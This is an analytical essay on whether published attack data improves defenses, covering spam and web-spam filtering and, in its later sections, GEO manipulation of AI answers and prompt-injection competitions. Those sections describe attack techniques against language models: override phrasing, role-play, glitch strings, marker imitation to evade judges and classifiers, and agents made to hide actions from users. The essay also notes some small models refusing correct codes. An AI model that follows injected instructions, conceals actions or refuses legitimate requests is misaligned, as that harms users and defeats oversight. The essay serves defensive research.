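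The measured effects are large but concern only authentication. After Google began requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022, unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%. Valimail, which sells email authentication services, reports Google's figures on the 2024 rules in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion that year, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice.

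These numbers don't measure how much spam the rules stopped, because they would also improve if spammers started authenticating their mail. The rules also accept a DMARC policy of "none", under which a domain's owner doesn't ask receivers to block forged mail.

### Private reports from users

The complaint limits rely on information that only the mail provider has. When a Gmail user marks a message as spam, Google learns about an attack that got past its filter, often soon after the message arrived. This works even if the message came from a compromised account and passed every authentication check.

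In 2024, Google introduced a language model trained on spam, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Wen (2024), a product director at Google, writes in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that the model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day. In the first month of the holiday season, users reported 35% fewer scams than a year earlier.

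That drop probably reflects some real improvement, but users don't report scams that fool them, and user reports also depend on how many attacks scammers sent that year. Wen says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but gives no false-positive rate.

Wen also expected attackers to change their methods and return in a second wave that season, and promised that Google would adapt. Gmail's defense therefore seems to last because Google keeps updating it, and there is no evidence that any one version would stay effective for long.

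Only a few companies can work this way. Pathak and colleagues found that 89% of the spam sent to their relay targeted large providers such as Yahoo, Gmail and Hotmail. They suggested that these providers could share what they learned with smaller ones.

Google had come to doubt that filtering was enough. It wrote on its security blog that safeguards create an arms race, and that it had started to target the businesses that supply criminals (Google, 2015). By studying how people registered Google accounts in bulk, it raised the black-market price of these accounts by 30% to 40%. This is one of the few direct measurements of a defense raising attackers' costs. However, it applies to newly created accounts, and a higher price for those might make stolen accounts more attractive.

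### From the spam message to the bank

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They gathered almost a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, counterfeit watches, software and other goods. They found that most spammers worked on commission for "affiliate programs", which ran the online shops and handled payment and delivery.

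One order shows how many countries the business spanned. On 27 October a botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. The link used a nine-day-old Russian domain name, with a directory server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a computer in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

The researchers traced payment for 76 purchases and found only 13 banks. Three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Banks were also the hardest resource to replace:

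| Resource | Alternatives in 2010 | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month |
| Card payments | Few banks willing to take the risk | Setup fees and a wait of days or weeks |

They proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served these sellers. Investigators could update the list of banks with a few test purchases, probably faster than a seller could find a new bank.

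Brand owners tried a related approach. A company would buy a counterfeit of its product and complain to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs over two years, placing 429 successful orders. Whenever a program stopped using a merchant account (an account for taking card payments), they checked what happened to their next purchase:

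| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, after complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Programs usually lost their banks because of complaints. Banks often held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a program that had to leave its bank could lose more than $1 million. Most pharmacies found another bank, but many software sellers did not. One software maker had pursued every seller and each new account the seller opened, and within weeks people in the trade were writing on forums that all the programs had closed. However, the numbers are small, and some purchases may have failed only because the seller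 suspected an investigator.

The surviving programs found ways around the complaints. Two programs that sold software kept their banks by no longer selling the complaining company's products. Pharmacies replaced branded drugs with generics, or disguised their sales as sales of groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments labeled with a false category rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% by the end of the study.

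Some pharmacies also tried to screen out investigators by phoning customers or demanding identity documents. These checks produced false positives and drove away real buyers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Sellers were losing sales on a large scale, and lost sales were the main cost of disguising spam in the 2004 game model.

McCoy and colleagues tracked merchant accounts and orders, so their study can't show whether people received less spam. The method also works only against sellers who take card payments. One of the three scams Wen called most common in late 2024 was extortion, which doesn't require a merchant account.

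### Live feeds and fixed datasets

Unlike a dataset released once, blocklists and user reports continuously supply new observations and let their operators correct old ones. This matters most for information that goes out of date quickly. A year-old list of botnet addresses would miss most current senders and block people who had since cleaned their computers or inherited a listed address. Spam text can stay useful for longer, as the slow decline of some SpamAssassin rules suggests.

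A feed can also be private. Google can learn from its users' reports without showing them to attackers, and AI developers can do the same with attacks on their own products. Anyone can query a public blocklist, so spammers can check whether their computers are listed. But they learn only when to replace a computer, and they still have to find another one. Attackers can also poison feeds that accept outside reports by submitting false ones.

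Public attack datasets contributed little to these defenses. SPF, DKIM and DMARC needed no attack data, and blocklists relied on fresh sightings. Levchenko and colleagues worked from live spam, some of it supplied by security companies and other partners. Wen doesn't say where the training data for Google's model came from, so some of it may have come from public archives. Public archives may also have helped indirectly, since researchers used collections such as TREC's to compare filtering methods that providers could then adopt.

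The closest thing to a public attack dataset in these cases was the list of banks in Levchenko and colleagues' paper. McCoy and colleagues report that affiliate programs used the Azerbaijani bank at the top of that list far less after the paper identified it. But Levchenko and colleagues report that three large programs had already moved to another bank in January 2011, and brand owners, card companies and the White House had begun discussing action against the bank accounts of such programs in 2010.

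## Public web-spam collections and search engines

Web spam provides the best evidence that old public attack data can stay useful. A filter trained on labels from 2006 sorted half a billion pages from 2009 about as well as filters trained on fresh labels. But nobody was trying to evade that filter. Spammers do try to manipulate search rankings, and search companies have had to keep changing their defenses even though they keep their ranking signals secret.

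### Keyword stuffing, link farms and cloaking

Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2011), in *Efficient and effective spam filtering and re-ranking for large web datasets*, describe two common forms of web spam. One is keyword stuffing, as on the shop page with its hidden copies of "garden hose". The other is the link farm, in which large numbers of plausible-looking pages link to one another to raise their scores on measures such as PageRank. PageRank rates a page more highly if many highly rated pages link to it.

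A single link farm can include thousands of sites. *The Classification Power of Web Features* (Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues, 2014) reports that one internet address in a 2010 crawl of European sites served 3,544 sites with names ending in "-palace.eu".

In cloaking, a site shows search engines one page and people another. Google's example is a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and visitors a page about discount drugs. Cloaking makes web spam hard to archive, because a research crawler may receive only the version meant for search engines.

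### The UK collections and the Web Spam Challenges

A laboratory at the University of Milan crawled the .uk domain in May 2006 and again in May 2007. Volunteers then labelled a sample of hosts (roughly, whole websites) as spam or not. The two public collections, *WEBSPAM-UK2006* and *WEBSPAM-UK2007*, contain the pages, the links between them and the volunteers' labels. *WEBSPAM-UK2007* covers 105,896,555 pages on 114,529 hosts. The maintainers advise against using the labels directly for search ranking or filtering.

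Researchers competed on these collections in the Web Spam Challenges of 2007 and 2008. A standard measure was AUC, the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen spam host a higher spam score than a randomly chosen honest one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect filter.

One of the best entries in a 2007 web-spam challenge relied on ordinary email spam filters, although many researchers had expected link patterns to identify spammers. Cormack (2007), in *Content-based Web Spam Detection*, ran two such filters on short text files about each host. The start of a prominent page gave an AUC of 0.939, and the host's name alone gave 0.864. The best single input, at 0.952, was a list of the names of hosts that linked to the site, which used link information only as text. All ten classifiers together reached 0.980 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data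 and tests on the rest. Cormack and colleagues later wrote that email filters had worked as well as link-graph methods in the challenge.

The winner of the 2008 challenge reached an AUC of 0.85 on the 2007 collection. Erdélyi and colleagues later raised this to 0.90 with better machine learning. They got 0.893 from page content alone, so data on links and changes over time added very little.

When spam is rare, a filter with an AUC of 0.90 can flag more honest hosts than spam hosts. Such a filter might catch 70% of spam hosts while flagging 10% of honest ones. Only about 5% of the labelled hosts in the 2007 collection were spam, so at those rates the filter would flag nearly three honest hosts for every spam host it caught.

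These tests also used hosts from the same crawl for training and testing, so they don't measure durability. If one host from a link farm was in the training set and another was in the test set, a filter could do well by recognizing the farm. The organizers of a 2010 contest prevented this by keeping all hosts with the same internet address in the same set. The best AUC for spam in that contest was lower, at 0.83, but the contest used different sites and the lower score may have other causes.

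The weak contribution of links also doesn't prove that a search engine could ignore them. Spammers can't change archived pages in response to a filter, but in live search they could reword a page much more easily than get reputable sites to link to it.

### A filter from 2006 on pages from 2009

In 2009 TREC, which had earlier organized the email spam tests, gave search researchers a collection called ClueWeb09. It held about a billion pages, half of them in English. When the researchers' systems searched the English pages, an average of only 2.5 of the first ten results were relevant.

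Cormack and colleagues suspected spam. They checked 756 top results from one of their own systems and judged 81% to be spam or junk. They then built three filters from different training data:

- **The 2006 labels.** They took one page from each labelled host in WEBSPAM-UK2006, which gave 767 spam pages and 7,474 others.
- **Popular searches.** They ran 1,000 popular searches from 2008, such as "britney spears", and labelled the top ten results of each as spam without looking at them. For honest examples they took 10,000 pages from a web directory edited by people.
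- **New labels.** They used the 756 pages they had just checked, which had taken two hours and twenty minutes to label.

A fourth filter averaged the scores of the other three.

The method came from one of the best email filters in TREC's 2007 test. It added up weights as naive Bayes does, but for sequences of four characters instead of words, and it ignored links. Training went through the examples once and changed the weights after each page:

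$$w \leftarrow w + 0.002\left(y - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}}\right)$$

Here *y* is 1 for spam and 0 for other pages, and the fraction is the filter's current estimate of the probability of spam. Only the weights of sequences that occur in the page change. If a spam page scores 0, the estimate is 50%, so the weight of each of its sequences rises by 0.001. If the page already scores 5, the estimate is over 99% and the weights barely change. An ordinary computer scored all 503,903,810 English pages in about 48 hours.

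The researchers tested the filters on pages that another of their systems had retrieved for different searches. This table gives each filter's AUC, both for recognizing spam and for recognizing pages that TREC's assessors had found irrelevant. The smaller set is a part of ClueWeb09 with about 50 million pages:

| Training data | Spam, all English pages | Spam, smaller set | Irrelevant, all English pages | Irrelevant, smaller set |
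|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 labels | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Popular searches | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| New labels | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The old labels worked about as well as the new ones for identifying spam, with a difference within the margin of error. They worked less well for identifying irrelevant pages, many of which may have been useless rather than spam.

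The filters also improved search results. Cormack and colleagues removed the pages with the highest spam scores from every system's results and estimated how many of the new top ten were relevant. All the filters did far better than removing pages at random. The filter trained on the 2006 labels improved results until it had removed half of the collection, and then results began to decline. On the full English set, results kept improving beyond that point with the filters trained on newer data.

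Cormack and colleagues show the gains from the separate filters only as curves, but give exact results for the combined filter. On the full set, removing 70% of pages raised the average number of relevant results in the top ten from 2.5 to 4.2. On the smaller set, removing 50% raised it from 3.7 to 4.6. One simple keyword system went from 0.8 to 4.4, above the best unfiltered system's 4.1. Another system had already used Yahoo's spam labels to reach 4.0, and reordering its results with the combined scores raised this to 4.7.

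The researchers published their scores for every page, and many groups used them in TREC's 2010 web search test. TREC also challenged groups to produce a better spam ranking, and nobody did.

### Why the old labels still worked

Web spam may simply have changed little between 2006 and 2009. In 2014 Erdélyi and colleagues still thought that the web spammer's toolkit "has not changed much recently". The filter was also trained on British sites and tested on the whole English-language web, so it must have learned fairly general signs of spam. It can't have relied on the technical details that the crawler recorded with each ClueWeb09 page, which its training pages lacked. Similar clues had spoiled Martins da Cruz and Cormack's first attempt to train an email filter on old mail.

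But the spam in ClueWeb09 was also a static attack, since Cormack and colleagues built their filter after the crawl. There is no sign that any search engine had used the 2006 labels.

The filter may have been catching many pages that no longer fooled the major search engines. A crawl collects failed spam along with successful spam. A page can stay online for years after Google stops showing it, and a simple research system may still rank it first. This could explain why the filter still worked in 2009, even if the commercial search engines that spammers were trying to fool had already penalized some of the same features.

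The experiment is good evidence that labels almost three years old can clean up a web archive. It can't show how long the filter would have kept working in a popular search engine, where spammers would have had a reason to study it. The scores also don't include a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Spam pages from 2006 and 2011

Another pair of public collections shows more change. Webb and colleagues built the Webb Spam Corpus in 2006 by following links in spam emails and saving the pages they led to. This gave them about 330,000 spam pages without anyone having to label them. Wang, Irani and Pu repeated the method in *Evolutionary Study of Web Spam*, using links from 6.3 million spam emails sent in 2010, and released a collection of similar size.

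Only 2.0% of the 2011 pages exactly matched a page from 2006. Two ranges of internet addresses hosted 84% of the 2006 spam but only about half of the 2011 spam, and Wang and colleagues suggest that blocklists had pushed spammers to new addresses. By 2011, Facebook had become one of the most common sites in the chains of redirects that led to spam pages. The frequent phrases on spam pages had also shifted from links and searching toward prices.

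These changes would have weakened some filters more than others. In 2008, Webb and colleagues detected 88.2% of web spam, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, using only a server's address and the technical headers it sent with each page. Such a filter would probably have become less accurate when the addresses changed. A filter based on short character sequences might have worked better, because changing one price stops two pages from matching exactly but leaves most of the sequences intact.

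Wang and colleagues left that comparison for later work, so the collections show that spam changed but not how much accuracy an old filter would have lost. The pages came from links in emails, and some of the spammers behind them may not have cared about search rankings. The crawl took place months after the emails arrived, and some sites had disappeared by then.

### A year of product searches

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed live search results for a year in *Is Google Getting Worse?* to see what happens when spammers can respond. They used 7,392 searches of the form "best [product]", such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They ran the searches in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October until September 2023. Google made eleven substantial changes to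 its ranking during that time.

The researchers were looking for low-quality product reviews written to earn commission through affiliate links, which earn a site money when a reader clicks through and buys something. Such links are legitimate in themselves, but they reward a site for ranking highly whether or not anyone has tested the product. Affiliate links appeared on 29% of Startpage's results and about 42% of Bing's, compared with 2.35% of pages in a general collection of popular web pages.

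Spam sites often vanished from Google's results within two weeks of an update. The updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect, reducing the number of affiliate links and removing several spam sites entirely. Between updates, pages with many affiliate links slowly regained their places. Some spam sites began as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced pages of Amazon products.

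Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the updates worked, but mostly only briefly. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Among the pages with the most links, Bing cut the number of affiliate links by almost 70% between February and August 2023, although the researchers couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. Over the same year, the text of results became more repetitive on all the search engines.

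The study covers only one profitable kind of search, and it doesn't measure how many legitimate sites the updates demoted. It also can't prove that the returning pages had adapted, since a search engine may have relaxed a penalty. Still, an arms race would likely produce repeated recoveries like these.

The researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a basic research search engine. Only 18% of its results had affiliate links, and it returned fewer spam sites than the commercial engines. This may be partly because ChatNoir searched a fixed collection of popular pages, and partly because spammers design their pages for Google and Bing and ignore ChatNoir. Spammers may also have ignored the filter trained on the 2006 labels, which would have protected it.

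### Why secrecy did not stop adaptation

Bevendorff and colleagues note that search companies reveal little about how they fight spam. But the rankings are public, so a spammer can publish two versions of a page, search for both and copy whichever ranks higher. This is slower than testing messages against an email filter, because the search engine must first find the page and many other things affect its ranking.

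Google tries to limit this feedback by forbidding automated searches without permission, including those that check a page's rank, but anyone can still search by hand.

Google publishes a description of what it counts as spam. In March 2024 it added three practices that had become more popular, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). Two of these are expired domain abuse and scaled content abuse. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and exploiting its old reputation, such as by putting casino pages on a former school's site. Scaled content abuse means producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created", which covers text from language models as well as text copied from other sites.

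The third practice, site reputation abuse, is publishing on someone else's site to benefit from its good ranking. Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* describes a payday lender that pays a respected website to carry its pages. Bevendorff and colleagues had found a similar practice in magazines that added low-quality review sections to their usual journalism.

No filter can classify such pages correctly from the text alone, because the same article may be acceptable on one site and spam on another. Google uses human reviewers, who consider whether the host site exercises editorial control. The policy led to a dispute over false positives. Publishers complained to the European Commission, which said that Google was demoting news sites for carrying content from commercial partners. Google replied that the policy protected users and that a German court had upheld it.

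Google yielded to regulators in August 2026, and penalties that reviewers impose under this policy no longer affect what users see in the European Economic Area, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google may still rank the disputed section of a site separately from the rest, so that it doesn't automatically inherit the site's reputation. This defense became weaker because regulators objected to its side effects, not because spammers had found a way around it.

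Google has kept extending its rules and filters. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes reports that a recent update mainly affected mass-produced AI text. In October 2026, Google expanded its advice on spam posted by users to cover tools that let people publish generated content or web apps, according to *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026).

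### Pages written to influence AI answers

Many people now ask an AI assistant instead of reading a list of search results. The assistant retrieves web pages, gives them to a language model and returns one answer. Companies therefore pay for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing pages so that assistants will use them. Some GEO only makes useful information easier to find, but some is disguised advertising, and a few pages contain indirect prompt injections.

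By June 2026, Google had expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*).

Older defenses still stop most traditional web spam. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that search engines built on language models filtered out 98.2% of it when retrieving pages. Newer tactics aimed at the language model, which the older filters were not built to protect, still reached the stage where the model writes the answer. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) reports the same pattern and attributes it to Chen and colleagues.

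In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a commercial GEO network in China. They invented a company, paid a GEO vendor for two articles promoting it, and noted which accounts published them. They then searched three Chinese publishing platforms for the other clients those accounts promoted, which led them to more accounts. An account counted as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two others. In a hand-labelled sample, 92.3% of the accounts this rule accepted belonged to the network.

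The researchers analyzed 1,985 accounts and found 466,357 promotional articles. Unlike most spam in earlier studies of Chinese search engines, almost all the articles about smaller brands advertised ordinary goods and services. Many were ranked lists that put the client first. On the network's main platform, such lists grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, for recommendations in categories the network was targeting. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% were articles by the network's known accounts. The network's share could be up to 20% if every page that named the client is included, but some of those pages were probably independent coverage. In a second test, with eight assistants and 14 clients, answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same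 category 68% of the time.

Some answers repeated the network's wording. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant to rank makers of road bikes, two of its three answers described "one king and four queens". The maker they called the king was a client named in 1,185 of the network's articles. The 52% figure doesn't measure the articles' effect, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these brands without them. The questions also came from categories where the network was active, so its overall share of citations is probably much lower.

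Search companies have begun to respond. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Google's AI answers now cite fewer lists in which a company ranks itself first, and that 83% of the answers that do cite such a list leave that company out. A company can avoid this problem by having its list published under another name, a service the Chinese network sells.

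Tang and colleagues argue that filters can't rely on the text, since each article looks normal by itself, and that platforms should look for coordinated accounts instead. They plan to release their tools and a version of their dataset with the account names disguised. A GEO vendor that reads the paper could spread its posts over more days and stop reusing titles. Hiding the client's name would be harder, because an advertisement has to name what it is selling.

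## Prompt-injection competitions that published their attacks

Serious prompt injections are still hard to find on the open web, so researchers who want thousands of examples usually ask people to write them. Since 2023 they have run competitions and games in which players try to take control of a language model. HackAPrompt, Tensor Trust and LLMail-Inject published almost everything their players wrote. Some of the largest recent competitions have kept most of their attacks private.

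### HackAPrompt

HackAPrompt gave contestants ten small applications built on language models, such as a translation bot, and asked them to make each one print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a secret key. The applications had little protection beyond their own instructions and a few crude filters. One filter banned certain words, and another put a backslash before every character the contestant typed. Contestants could read the instructions they were attacking, choose among three models and see every response.

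*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people attacked ten applications. Within a few days they had beaten nine. Nobody beat the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have had no solution. The researchers concluded that defenses written into a prompt do not work.

Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* lists an open dataset among the contest's goals. One part of the published dataset holds 560,161 attempts from the practice page, of which 7.7% succeeded. The other holds 41,596 prompts from official entries, of which 83% succeeded, so someone looking for attacks to copy would start there.

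The rules influenced what people wrote. Contestants lost points for long prompts and earned double for beating ChatGPT, which tended to add unwanted words after the target phrase. One team prevented this by padding its prompt with thousands of words, which left room for only a very short reply. The trick raised contest scores but would probably not help someone who wanted an assistant to forward a private file. A detector trained on this data could also score well just by checking for "PWNED", much as filters trained on Enron's mail could treat "Dave" as a sign that a message was legitimate.

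Schulhoff and colleagues told their sponsors in advance that they would publish the prompts, and gave companies no early access. They argued that plenty of jailbreaks were already online and that the prompts themselves contained nothing harmful. But they also saw that attackers could use the data to learn the word frequencies a simple filter might use to detect injections, and then word their prompts to evade it. Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 how well this works against spam filters.

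### Tensor Trust

In Tensor Trust, an online game, each player had a bank account guarded by a language model. The player wrote instructions meant to make the model output "access granted" only when someone typed a secret code. Other players tried to break in by getting the model to reveal the code or by overriding the instructions. A successful attacker stole part of the balance. Attackers could not see the instructions, but they could read the model's replies.

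Players could not defend themselves with a model that refused everyone, because the game would not let them save a defense that rejected the correct code (a false positive).

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defenses. The dataset includes the model's replies, the access codes, the time of each attack and an ID number for each player, so anyone can follow a player's attempts in order. Few attack datasets record both attacks and defenses in this much detail.

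The records show that players learned from one another by studying the attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and reusing the best ideas. At first most of them asked for access. Later many switched to a role-playing story, and then to a rare string of letters that GPT-3.5, the model behind the game, could not repeat properly. The string came from a list of similar strings posted online. Another popular trick, long runs of repeated characters, had appeared on Twitter. These attackers therefore used published weaknesses within weeks, although they were playing a game and had nothing to lose.

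Old attacks also kept working against weak opponents. Top-ranked players reused them on lower-ranked accounts until the developers imposed restrictions, such as a ban on vowels. Anyone attacking a poorly defended product can likewise reuse attacks from a public archive.

Toyer and colleagues built two tests from the data, one with 775 attempts to override a defense and one with 569 attempts to extract the code. They kept only attacks that worked on at least two of three reference models, so those three were bound to do badly. Among the other models, GPT-4 did best at resisting attacks while still accepting the right code. Small versions of Llama 2 looked secure partly because they refused so often, as on JailbreakBench. One rejected a correct code, replying that it might not be ethical to deny someone access because of one answer.

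The researchers then adapted three of the attacks to make ChatGPT, Claude and Bard tell a joke they would normally refuse to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots. The other two attacks did no better than irrelevant text. More dangerous requests needed further work by hand.

The researchers warned the companies before publishing, but still named the products. They reasoned that jailbreak websites keep up with new models and would be more useful to an attacker than examples from September 2023. That is a fair argument that publishing the attacks does little harm, but it also weakens the case that publishing them helps, because a defense trained only on those attacks will go out of date just as quickly.

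### LLMail-Inject

The first two contests tested direct injections, which players typed into the prompt. LLMail-Inject tested indirect injections against defenses that security researchers had designed. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) introduced a simulated email assistant that could read a user's mail and take actions such as sending messages.

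The player was an outsider who could only send the user an email. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past a defense and make the assistant do something the user had not requested. In some scenarios, the assistant did not fetch the player's email by default, so the player had to write one that the assistant would select. In others, the player had to extract information from the user's inbox.

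Players faced four kinds of defense, separately and combined:

| Defense | Method |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | Classifies the text as an attack or harmless |
| TaskTracker | Checks the model's internal activity for signs that it has strayed from the user's task |
| LLM as a judge | Asks a language model whether the text is an attack |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions |

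Contestants could attack two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources. Each combination of scenario, model and defense was a separate level.

The first phase of LLMail-Inject ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that 621 participants in 224 teams made 370,724 submissions. The winner, a one-person team, and the runner-up each solved 36 levels, and the next two teams each solved 35.

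These attacks were adaptive because the organizers told players which defenses they faced. Microsoft's post doesn't compare success rates for the different defenses, but the prizewinners' comments show how players adjusted. One prizewinner, Tsun-Han Chiang, first imitated the hidden markers that separate the parts of a conversation. The judge could detect this, so Chiang tried web formatting code, which contains many of the same symbols, and experimented with other languages and random characters. A team from the security company Trend Micro tailored its attacks to how each model distributes its attention. Its members thought their experience building injection detectors had given them an early advantage.

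The contest was harder than a real attack in one respect, because players couldn't read the assistant's reply. The winner pointed out that a real attacker "would test on their own accounts first", as spammers can with free mail accounts.

A second phase began on 13 March 2025. Microsoft reused two scenarios and added a blocklist, built from the first phase's submissions, that was meant to stop successful attacks and paraphrases of them. It also upgraded both classifiers, cleaned the incoming text, and rewrote the instructions for the judge and the assistant. It invited players to find new strategies.

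This was close to a proper durability test, but the organizers changed so much between the two phases that comparing them can't show how much the old attacks helped. Running some of the new levels without the blocklist would have made that clearer. The post calls the blocklist "high-precision", meaning it should seldom flag harmless mail, but gives no false-positive rate.

The organizers later released 208,095 unique attacks from 839 participants, along with the code for the challenge. Since the first phase alone drew 370,724 submissions, at least two in five must have repeated an earlier one. A capable attacker might find the code more useful than the emails, because they can use it to rebuild much of the contest and practice unnoticed, at least against defenses they can run on their own computers. Aitel made the same objection about software in his reply to Swire.

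### Whether the data improved defenses

The best-documented defensive use of LLMail-Inject's attacks is the blocklist, which the organizers built before they released the dataset, so it did not depend on publication.

HackAPrompt is a similar case. Schulhoff and colleagues reran prompts that had succeeded in the contest, on the same models and on newer ones. Many prompts that had worked on ChatGPT no longer did, because OpenAI had updated the model. Random variation doesn't seem to explain this. On FLAN-T5, an open model that had not changed, only about 10% of the previously successful prompts failed, all of them on a level where the secret key changed each time.

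The researchers took the drop as a sign that OpenAI was working to block such attacks. The published dataset probably contributed little to the drop, because the updated version dates from June 2023 and their paper appeared in November. OpenAI also sponsored the contest, and every prompt aimed at ChatGPT passed through its servers, so it could see the attacks before anyone published them.

The update made the model resistant to many of HackAPrompt's prompts, but the defense did not last long against new ones. Tensor Trust used the same June version of the model, and Toyer and colleagues identified 3,912 different attacks that appeared to have worked on it. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and amateurs wrote many of Tensor Trust's defenses.

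Neither of the 2023 research groups trained a defense on its data, but both offered the data to others for that purpose. There appears to be no published evidence that a defense trained on any of the three datasets proved durable. The data may still be useful, since most tests of detectors use existing attacks and could easily have missed a benefit against later ones.

### Competitions that keep their attacks private

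Competitions have since moved on to AI agents, which can use tools, edit code and operate a computer. In the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025, people attacked 22 models equipped with simulated tools. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organizers did not release the attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that OpenAI's o3 model may look weaker than it was because it was added to the contest late. By then, participants had probably learned which attacks worked on the other models.

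The security company Gray Swan, which ran that contest on its platform, followed it with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an attacker controls one piece of text that the agent reads. In one of them, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action. In almost every scenario, the agent also had to give the user no hint of it.

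The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attacks would probably succeed less often, because contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to trigger. But a low rate may still be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

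Most of the successful attacks are not public. Dziemian and colleagues divided the material according to who would receive it:

| Recipient | Material |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The test environment and 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model |
| Participating AI companies | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| UK and US government AI institutes | All the competition data |
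| Others who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks |

The 95 public attacks are about 1% of the successful ones, and the organizers chose them because they did not work on any of the closed models. They are therefore of little use to someone attacking ChatGPT or Claude, and outside researchers can learn little from them about which attacks do work on those models. A small company that builds its own agent gets much less help than the companies that took part.

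This applies Swire's information-sharing policy to prompt injections, and there is a good case for it. Some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. A defender could study those templates for a common weakness, but an attacker could use them immediately. The most important defenders are a few large companies that an organizer can contact directly, which was not the case for spam filtering in 2004.

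Even the full dataset is far from a complete list of attacks. Successful attacks grew roughly in line with attempts until the end of the contest, so participants were not running out of ways to break the models. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so some of the later successes may have been slight variations of earlier ones.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that any fixed set of attacks goes out of date quickly, and they have repeated the competition with new scenarios and models, as they planned. By August 2026 the arena had run in six periods, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for injections that work on agents as companies deploy them. The arena is now more like a private, continually updated source of attacks than an archive like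 HackAPrompt's.

### Prompt injections on live web pages

If attackers were using the published collections, some of their injections might appear on web pages that AI systems read. Two 2026 studies searched for injections in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl. The search found 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages came from only 285 of nearly 25 million hosts. Two other search services brought the total to about 15,400 injections.

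Most of the injections were simple and repetitive. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them, and the ten most widespread all told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The most common template then asked for random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code.

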